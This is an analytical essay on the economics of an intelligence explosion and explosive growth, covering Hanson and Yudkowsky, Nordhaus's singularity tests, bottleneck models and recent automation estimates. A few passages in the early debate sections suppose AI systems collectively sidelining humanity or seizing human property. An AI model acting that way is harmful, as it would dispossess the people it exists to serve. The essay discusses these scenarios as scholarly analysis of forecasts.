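Hanson's main objection was to the fifth premise. He asked readers to imagine a company that secretly uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, and that information leaks. Farming spread its gains more widely than the rise of humans had, and industry spread its gains more widely still.

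Yudkowsky expected much less sharing between AI systems than Hanson did, because systems with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms, and a discovery inside one may be useless to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then converge on common standards, because developers who share improvements overtake those who work alone. Yudkowsky also thought that small leads would matter more. If simulated researchers ran 10,000 times faster than people, a fifty-minute lead would equal almost a year of work at human speed.

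Hanson also expected simulated researchers, and thought the first human-level machines would be "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He thought the leading project might be about a year ahead of its rivals, its owners might make trillions of dollars, and its home country might become as dominant as Britain once was. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, thought Hanson was greatly underestimating the leader's advantage. He argued that a government could copy a few loyal experts a million times, giving it a workforce with shared aims and no reason to leak secrets. Hanson pointed out that even twins fight, and doubted that the copies would stay so united.

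Hanson expected growth far beyond the 20 or 30 percent that economists now call explosive, but he thought a sudden takeover by one system very unlikely. Yudkowsky objected that even if no AI pulls ahead of the others, AIs as a group may pull ahead of humanity and agree to do without it. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would not risk those institutions by robbing the humans who shared them.

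The two met again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. During the debate, support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, leaving 20 more people undecided.

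### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated his case in terms closer to Hanson's. An AI can invest intellectual work in making itself more intelligent, then reinvest the greater intelligence in the same way. The outcome depends on the return on each round. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), who had read the whole debate, found the new paper more rigorous and systematic.

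Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Without the delay before a small fraction of the neutrons emerged, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI's rounds would be long if it had to wait for a new chip factory, but short if it could rewrite its software or take over other people's servers.

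He described three cases:

- **k below one.** Returns fall off so steeply that reinvestment adds almost nothing. Suppose that the gain is the natural logarithm of the effort. An effort of 1,000 units yields 6.908 units of improvement, and adding that improvement to the effort raises the yield only to 6.915.
- **k slightly above one.** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole world economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
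- **k far above one, with short rounds.** A single system improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

If k and the length of each round stay constant, growth is only exponential, however steep. For the growth rate to keep rising, k must rise or the rounds must get shorter, as they would if the AI made itself faster.

Yudkowsky favoured the third case but gave no estimate of k, and thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough for a calculation like Fermi's. His evidence was largely the evolutionary record from the debate, which may not show what is easy for engineers. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which past observations would refute it. An economist could work with that request, which also showed how little either side had measured.

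### Caplan's objections and a wider silence

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, was one of the few economists who replied in public. On the economics blog Econlib (2013), he agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would emerge gradually and in many places, but wondered why Hanson thought superintelligence plausible at all. He argued that highly intelligent people do not keep getting more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Readers replied that people cannot edit their brains as programmers edit software, and that a process may go a very long way before it levels off. Both replies seem right.

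Caplan made a more specific criticism of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* on Econlib in 2016. The book assumes that an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", would double every month. One of Hanson's reasons was that a 3D printer could already make half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could still copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real growth, including zoning rules, natural resources and the need for human workers wherever ems do a crucial job badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

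Caplan dismissed Hanson's other reason, the pattern of past growth modes, on the ground that almost all fantastic claims are false. This reply is weaker than the one about bottlenecks, because it would have led a sensible person in 1700 to rule out twentieth-century growth. Caplan also thought that Hanson's premises were more alarming than Hanson acknowledged. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be about 40 percent. Caplan expected ems to be docile, if anyone ever managed to create them.

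People who looked for economic work on the subject beyond this small circle reported finding very little. Hanson said so in his 2001 paper. In 2010 Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological acceleration and found a "notable lack" of any that dealt with an intelligence explosion. FAI found many scientists and business people in the acknowledgements of Kurzweil's two books, but no economists. Much of the argument took place on blogs and in a technical report that MIRI published itself, where few academic economists would have come across it. Economists' silence is therefore poor evidence that they had considered and rejected the idea.

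## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus built a growth model in which the economy explodes, worked out how the approach to the explosion would look in the national accounts, and checked American data for the signs. Almost no other economist had done this by then. He circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021, and in each version he concluded that the singularity was not near. In the 2015 version, he wrote that he was arguing neither for nor against the idea, and hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard. In the published introduction, which an investment blog reprinted as *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he called the conclusion tentative and offered the tests as early warning signs.

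Nordhaus estimated in the 2017 draft that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, and he started by asking why living standards had not improved at a comparable rate. People need food as well as information, and firms also need labour, energy and materials. So his central question was how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in how firms produce.

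### When consumers switch to information

The economist William Baumol had argued that shifts in spending tend to slow an economy down. Productivity rises quickly in some industries and hardly at all in others, such as live music. The products of the slow industries become relatively more expensive, and if people keep buying them, those industries take a growing share of spending.

Nordhaus asked whether the same mechanism could run in reverse. He considered an economy that produces only information and handicrafts, with productivity rising only in information. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, spending shifts to handicrafts and growth falls towards the handicraft rate. If it is above one, spending shifts to information and growth rises.

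Growth rises slowly, however. With an elasticity of σ, the ratio of information spending to handicraft spending grows at σ − 1 times the gap in productivity growth. If σ is 1.25 and the gap is 10 points, the ratio grows by 2.5 percent a year. The share of American consumption spent on computers grew at close to that rate, from about 2 percent in 2000 to about 2.6 percent a decade later. The shift added roughly 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. At that pace, computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

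Growth also has a limit, because even if people spent everything on information, consumption would grow only as fast as productivity in making it, which rises 10 percent a year in the example. Nordhaus called this mechanism a demand-side singularity in 2015. By 2017 he had renamed it "growth euphoria" and wrote that only substitution in production can make growth unbounded.

Nordhaus found little sign of euphoria, in which spending shifts toward the goods whose prices fall fastest. In data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, those goods tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The pattern reversed between 1990 and 2013, as the internet spread, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

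### When machines make machines

Production has no such ceiling, because firms can use information capital (computers, software and the like) to make more of it. Nordhaus took the standard Solow–Swan model and assumed that all technical progress happens in capital:

Y = F(AK, L)

Here K is capital, L is labour, and A is the productivity of capital, which rises at a constant rate h. Each year a fraction s of output goes into new capital and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out. The growth rate of output is

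g = α(h + g_K) + (1 − α)n

where g_K is the growth rate of capital, n is that of labour, and α is the capital share, assuming competitive markets. As machines improve and multiply, effective capital AK outgrows labour, and the elasticity of substitution determines what happens to α:

- With an elasticity below one, α falls towards zero and g falls to n. Output per person stops growing however good the machines become, because labour is the bottleneck.
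- With an elasticity of exactly one, α stays constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so g = n + αh / (1 − α). If α is one third and h is 10 percent, output per person grows by 5 percent a year.
- With an elasticity above one, α rises towards one and labour ceases to matter. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, so capital grows at scA − δ and output at g = h + scA − δ. Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate itself ends up rising exponentially.

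Growth accelerates quickly in the last case. Suppose that a fifth of output goes into new capital, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially produces half its own value annually. With h at 10 percent, growth starts at 15 percent a year. After seven years, A has doubled and growth is 25 percent. Growth reaches 45 percent after 14 years and 85 percent after 21.

Output remains finite at every date, unlike in the one-equation model with φ above one. Because h is constant, machines do not get better at improving machines. Nordhaus's singularity is therefore explosive growth without an intelligence explosion, caused by machines multiplying while they improve at a steady rate.

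Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. The simulation holds labour constant, raises capital productivity by 10 percent a year, and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, though slower gains in capital productivity would delay this considerably. The 2015 and 2017 drafts report the same run, and the data files Nordhaus deposited with the published version include a simulation file of the same name.

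Wages also explode, growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, even though workers' share of income falls toward zero. With an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow four fifths as fast as output because machines still complement workers a little. In Hanson's model, wages fall instead because machines are perfect substitutes for human workers.

Nordhaus took the scenario seriously. When an early reader objected that aeroplanes and calculators never made people obsolete, Nordhaus answered that going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. He answered the objection that physics sets limits by pointing out that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. He also expected rival powers to build superintelligent machines, and thought the machines might become adversaries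 too.

### The six tests

The 2017 draft has six tests of whether the American economy is on a path of explosive growth. Nordhaus defined the singularity as arriving when growth exceeds 20 percent a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data in the 2017 draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates for 1948–2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
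| Productivity growth rising | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital share rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property went from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
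| Productivity rising outside information technology, as a sign of hidden gains | No general acceleration | Negative |

In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus tested whether capital goods were getting cheaper at an increasing rate and whether wage growth was rising, instead of testing the elasticity and hidden gains. Neither was happening. The price of capital relative to wages fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s but only 0.5 percent a year in 2000–12, and real wage growth had slowed. Including the demand side, the draft had five negative results and two positive ones.

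The model cannot explode if the elasticity stays below one, so this number matters most, but it is also the one the data determine least well. Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 for 1948–2014 if technical progress favoured neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 if progress steadily favoured one of them. Published estimates varied about as much, from 0.7 for American manufacturing to roughly 1.25 in work on the worldwide fall in labour's share of income. The simulation used a value from the top of this range. For information-processing equipment, Nordhaus estimated about 1.6 over 1929–2015 but only 0.7 since 2000, and he wrote that on this question the data "speak softly if at all".

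One of the negative results, a falling ratio of capital to output, is probably poor evidence that a singularity is far away. The ratio also eventually falls in the explosive case, because output per unit of capital rises with A. Adjusting capital for its quality does not fix the test, because the ratio of AK to output then levels off at 1/c instead of accelerating.

Nordhaus used the test for hidden gains to answer Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus pointed out that businesses buy 77 percent of information technology. If statisticians underrate the improvement in an airline's computers, the gain shows up as unexplained productivity growth in the airline industry. He found no such surge outside computers and electronics, where total factor productivity grew by 7.6 percent a year from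 1987 to 2014. No other industry on his list reached 3 percent.

The part that consumers buy comes to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that the statistics understate productivity growth in these purchases by 10 percent a year, which he considered an upper bound. Both drafts put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 percent a year, but this is an arithmetical error. The correct figure is 0.25 percent, a quarter of measured productivity growth since 2000. That is too large to dismiss, as he did, but still far too small to conceal an explosion.

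### Extrapolating to 2100

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent. The actual share was near 40 percent in the mid-2010s, and Nordhaus estimated that for the economy as a whole it had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent in 85 years, or about 2100.

He called the exercise primitive and allowed 20 years either way, depending on which years are used to measure the trend. That margin looks too narrow, because his own estimate of the trend since 1990 is only about 0.2 points a year, which would put the date after 2200. He also noted that housing and measurement problems might account for much of the rise, in which case the trend has little to do with information technology.

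A straight-line projection leaves out the acceleration that Nordhaus's model predicts, but including it makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose that the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant, and capital is worth two and a half years' output and grows by 3 percent a year after 5 percent depreciation. Capital productivity must then improve by about 6.8 percent a year for the capital share to rise from 40 percent at the observed pace. Running the model forward from there, the share reaches 80 percent after about 65 years instead of 85, which moves the date from 2100 to about 2080.

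### What a threshold would hide

The more serious objection is that the relevant process may not have started yet. One reader of Nordhaus wrote on an online forum that self-accelerating improvement in intelligence, which begins only once AI crosses a threshold, is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

Trammell and Korinek describe a model, based partly on Hanson's, that shows how this could happen even without any improvement in intelligence. As in his model, nobody builds robot workers until they are cheap enough. Output is

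Y = A(zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

where z is the share of capital that takes the form of ordinary equipment and 1/θ is the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Firms start building robots when that price falls below (1 − α)/α times the amount of capital per worker. If α is one third, the break-even price is twice the capital per worker.

Suppose that each worker has $200,000 of capital, growing by 2 percent a year, and that a robot costs $800,000. The break-even price is $400,000. If the price of robots stays constant, the growth in capital per worker brings the economy to the threshold in 35 years. If robots get 10 percent cheaper each year, it takes between five and six years. Before either economy reaches the threshold, both have a capital share of exactly one third, an elasticity of exactly one and steady growth, so Nordhaus's tests would give the same result for each. Trammell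 and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, whether or not the data suggest that it is imminent.

A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today does not rule out an explosion either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn from the data that the economy generates. More capital yields more data, and better data make capital more productive. Together these effects can send output to infinity in finite time, although neither can do so alone. Better data also gradually let machines take over the tasks that people do, so this can happen even if capital and labour are complements at first. Nordhaus had assumed that labour and capital are good substitutes and that capital improves at a fixed rate.

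Even with a threshold, the economic series are useful, because they start to move once the economy has crossed it. In the robot example, the capital share begins to climb as soon as firms build robots. For the share to rise from one third to 80 percent, capital per worker divided by the price of a robot must rise eightfold. If robots get 10 percent cheaper each year and capital per worker grows by 2 percent, that takes about 17 years, or somewhat less if capital accumulates faster. The share would rise by nearly three percentage points a year at first, six times the rate that Nordhaus measured. If the price of robots halved every year, the whole change would take about three years, which leaves little time to detect it in statistics that are published late and then revised.

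It is also hard to see how machines could take over production without affecting these series. Trammell and Korinek found one exception, in which machines replace people in making machines but not in making consumer goods. Capital can then multiply rapidly while labour's share stays constant, but only if the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly one. Apart from such special cases, flat data are good evidence against the claim that an economic singularity is already well under way. They are weak evidence about whether one will begin in ten years, and weaker still about AI systems that improve one another inside a company, where capability could rise for some time before it affected national income.

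### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Philip Trammell keep a version of the scoreboard that Nordhaus had hoped for. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American indicators and updates them monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the others for these reasons:

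- Timely and consistent estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are hard to maintain and to interpret.
- The ratio of capital to output could move either way, since some kinds of capital may multiply early but each unit should eventually produce more.
- Regular estimates of productivity gains missing from the official accounts do not exist, though the lab plans to add its own.

The additions include output growth, energy use and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. (In 2017 Nordhaus had written that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but in his own equations the return on capital rises with A.) The most original addition traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to measure how much of it goes to the owners of capital. If that share were 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making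 machines with no human labour at any stage. This share is a closer measure of the loop in Nordhaus's model than the national capital share is.

To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate the values the series might have today if it had stayed flat at its 2010 level. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against.

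The reading of 1 July 2026 was:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
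| Against (0) | None |

The researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called the Takeoff Tracker, interest rates were still rated neutral, and Trammell said there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in macroeconomic data.

If nothing had changed since 2010, one would expect two or three of the twelve indicators to rate as mild or strong evidence for a singularity by chance, and about as many to count against it. Instead, six rated as mild or strong and none counted against, which suggests that something has changed, though related indicators tend to move together. But because each indicator is compared with a flat line, any steady rise since 2010 counts as evidence, whatever caused it. The researchers chose this comparison because they consider the persistence of a trend informative. Both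 strong ratings went to series that continued their historical upward trends. The capital share was already rising when Nordhaus first measured it, years before people used large language models at work.

The neutral ratings are more informative, and they include all three measures of growth and both supply-chain measures. Capital's share was flat or slightly falling in electronics, the industry where one would expect machines to start reproducing themselves.

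### Productivity and labour's share in 2026

Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised American productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics believed AI was making a large contribution. Output in the information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and Brown thought this pattern had gone on too long to be a correction of earlier overhiring.

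Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) were less impressed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was still small, and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Investment in data centres had climbed sharply, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Their account fits Brown's observation, since productivity has long grown fastest in information technology. The 7.6 percent annual growth that Nordhaus found in computers and electronics had not accelerated growth in the rest of the economy, as AI would have to do for a singularity to occur.

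The July reading from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab is consistent with them for the economy as a whole, since productivity growth showed no break from recent levels. Capital's share of income was still rising at labour's expense, but it kept to the old trend. The robot model predicts a sharp break in that trend, with labour losing nearly three percentage points of national income a year from the start.

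## Bottlenecks and the limits to growth from automation

The computing power on a desk in 2026 is roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that someone in 1970 who foresaw such cheap computing might well have expected most workers to become obsolete. Economists explain the steady growth by pointing to bottlenecks, tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, called this a fairly standard economist's take. It is also the profession's best argument against explosive growth, because it applies even if machines become infinitely good at most of what people do.

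### Baumol's cost disease

Nordhaus's test of consumer spending looked for the reverse of a mechanism William Baumol described in 1967, in which spending shifts towards industries whose productivity grows slowly. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of the economy in this way, while health care and education have expanded. These services have also become more expensive, an effect economists call the cost disease, because hospitals and schools must pay wages that keep up with what their workers could earn elsewhere.

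*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, a 2023 essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned $17.47 an hour on average when the average wage in India was $2 to $3. The difference arises because employers in a rich city have to match what other jobs there pay, not because of skill at pouring coffee.

In 2023, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang applied Baumol's argument to AI in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They imagined an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size.

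### Zeira's task model

Baumol took it as given that some industries improve faster than others. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model describes the automation that may lie behind the difference. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues present, output depends on a list of tasks:

Y = A X₁^a₁ X₂^a₂ … Xₙ^aₙ

The exponents measure how important each task is, and they add up to one. At first only people can do a task, and one worker produces one unit of it. After automation, one unit of capital does the same. The whole list then reduces to Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where α is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do, and also the capital share. In the long run output per person grows at

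g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 percent, output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the work, 2 percent when they do half, and 10 percent when they do nine tenths. Automation raises growth because an economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers.

Zeira's model implies that growth and the capital share should both have risen as machines took over tasks during the past two centuries, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors instead changed Zeira's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. An elasticity of one means that a large enough supply of one task can always make up for a shortage of another.

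### When half the work becomes free

Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5, and that there are two tasks, each of which accounts for half of all costs. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Suppose output depends on two tasks, each starting at 1, so output is also 1. If machines do ten times as much of the first task and the second stays the same, output rises to 1.8. With a hundred times as much, it rises to 1.98, and even an infinite amount only doubles it. Similarly, if a commute takes half an hour by train and half an hour on foot, an instantaneous train still leaves half an hour of walking.

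Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If tasks that account for a fraction s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This assumes that the output of the remaining tasks doesn't change. But the people who used to do the free tasks could move to the others. If people did all the work to begin with, and those who moved were as good at their new jobs as the people already there, the second task would double and so would total output. For the case in which half the work becomes free, the results are:

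| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers do nothing | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1 percent if it is 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They take this work to account for half of what workers earn, or a third of the economy. Output then rises by 50 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 18 percent if it is 0.3.

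These figures assume that the displaced office workers stay idle. If all of them moved into manual work and did it equally well, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 18. Even a limited gain can raise growth considerably while it lasts, since 50 percent spread over a decade would add about four percentage points to annual growth.

### Automation with steady growth

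Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote their paper in 2017. It was published in 2019 in the volume from a Toronto conference at which the National Bureau of Economic Research hoped to set economists' agenda for studying AI. They took Zeira's tasks and set the elasticity of substitution between them below one, so that more of one task could not easily make up for less of another. Automation then affects capital's share of income in two opposing ways. When machines take over a task, the income from it goes to capital. But as machines become more plentiful, their products get cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, as Baumol described.

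If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, the same number of workers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. Since those tasks are the bottleneck, output keeps rising, and growth settles at θ / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and θ is 1 percent, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Machines do 63 percent of tasks after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries. Yet in the simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, capital's share of income levels off at about a third, and workers earn the other two thirds for the few tasks they still do.

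Automation can go on for centuries without violating Kaldor's facts, but only if machines do not improve in any other way. Once machines such as tractors also get better, the growth rate or the capital share will generally rise. The economists could roughly reproduce the recent American pattern of slow growth and a high capital share by alternating thirty years of progress in automation with thirty years of none. In another of their simulations, the capital share stays constant for 150 years while growth accelerates. Growth can therefore accelerate even when the capital share is flat, which Nordhaus would have counted as evidence against a singularity.

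Research has its own list of tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year, technology grows in the long run at

(θ / (1 − σ) + n) / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. This is Jones's 1995 formula with an extra term for automation. In the original, growth dies away once the population stops growing. Here a fixed number of researchers can sustain it. With φ at −2.1, the unfavourable estimate, and an elasticity of 0.5, technology grows by about 0.6 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks annually, and by 3.2 percent if they take over 5 percent.

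### Conditions for a singularity

Aghion and his co-authors distinguished an explosion in which the growth rate rises without limit from one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Their models allow both:

| Tasks that machines do | Result |
|---|---|
| All tasks in making goods | The growth rate rises without limit, as in Nordhaus's model |
| All tasks in research | Output becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero |
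| Some of each, with an elasticity of one | Output becomes infinite in finite time if machines do enough of them |
| Some of each, with an elasticity below one | No explosion |

In the second row, φ only has to exceed zero, rather than one as in the one-equation model, because better technology also makes it possible to build more research machines. The estimate of −2.1 is below even this lower threshold, so automating research would not be enough by itself.

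For the third row, let α be the share of goods tasks that machines do and β their share of research tasks. If output is proportional to technology, there is an explosion when

(1 / (1 − α)) × (β / (1 − φ)) > 1

Suppose machines do the same share of tasks in goods production and in research. The share needed for explosive growth then depends on φ, which measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones. It must exceed a third if φ is 0.5, the generous estimate, and about 76 percent if φ is −2.1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, even automating 99 percent of them is not enough.

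Charles Jones had supplied the main evidence against models with explosive growth in 1995. In the 2017 paper, he and two other prominent growth theorists cited Good and Kurzweil, mentioned Yudkowsky's 2013 paper in a footnote, and worked out what would have to be true for an explosion to happen. The economist Seth Benzell, evaluating the paper for The Unjournal, judged that it had largely succeeded in setting an agenda and called its model a real innovation. After 2017, economists who rejected the idea could say which condition failed, and those who believed it had to explain how machines would come to do every essential task.

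### Measuring past automation

Aghion and his co-authors did not know how fast automation proceeds, so they assumed various rates. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, tried to measure it for the United States since 1950. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each, decade by decade. For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

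When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing at first, because it switches just when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

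They call this measurement "heroic", and it depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation. If that estimate is twice the true speed, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also set the elasticity between tasks, their other crucial number, at 0.3. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by moving whole tasks from people to machines. The share of private business output paid to the owners of computers also suggests a value below one. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent, even though computers had become vastly more powerful.

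### Growth paths to 2060 and beyond

The two economists then modeled a future in which output funds research, research makes machines better at every task, and machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They ran the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines keep improving at the past rate for private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve at the past rate for the computer industry.

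| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The second simulation begins in 2020 with growth at twice its actual trend, so its dates are only illustrative. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

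Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, which is the authors' guess at how fast people themselves improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. But in the private-business simulation the two cases look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one the economy was heading for until about 2100. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two gave in February, describes this as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

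The best-known figures come from an earlier version. In slides from January 2026, also called *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. By March they had lowered the elasticity they used from 0.5 to 0.3, which helps explain why the 2060 figure fell to 13 percent. They warned both times that the numbers might change.

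The revision also changed the long-run outcome in their baseline case, where the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes if a number they call Φ, which works like φ in the one-equation model, is above one. Φ was 1.40 in the January version and 0.95 in the March version. By their approximation, in which a higher elasticity raises Φ, most of the drop came from the change in elasticity.

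If Φ is 0.95, growth does not explode, but it still reaches 19 percent a year in the long run if the population grows at 1 percent. The formula for long-run growth is Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. If Φ were 0.90, growth would be 9 percent. The evidence on past automation is much too rough to distinguish between these values of Φ. The slow start is a more robust result because it appears in both the January and March versions, but it holds only if machines keep improving at about their historical pace.

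### Would AI remove the bottlenecks?

Critics dispute that condition. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) wrote that nothing in the model was particularly about AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years earlier. He accepted that the model described the past but doubted that it could predict the future.

Coey's first objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at all tasks, whereas real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks because those are the most profitable to fix. Jones's own reasoning supports Coey. He told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. But inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, and the measured pace of automation already includes whatever they achieved. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made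 it easier to solve the problems that held up earlier inventors.

He also pointed out that the model leaves out AI that improves itself. It has a single stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI counts the same as a better way to make cement. Either one speeds up research only by raising output, and with it the research budget. This gap matters most for an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few companies before national output rises. Automation could also advance fast enough to keep the bottlenecks from limiting growth, depending on the returns to automated research.

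Coey's other main proposal was to add digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. The model already lets capital replace people completely in any task, but Jones and Tonetti fitted it to a period when machines took on one job at a time, such as welding or typing. An AI system that could learn most jobs from instructions and examples would make machines better at many human tasks at once. Data ending in 2023 cannot show whether such a system is near. Coey admitted that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

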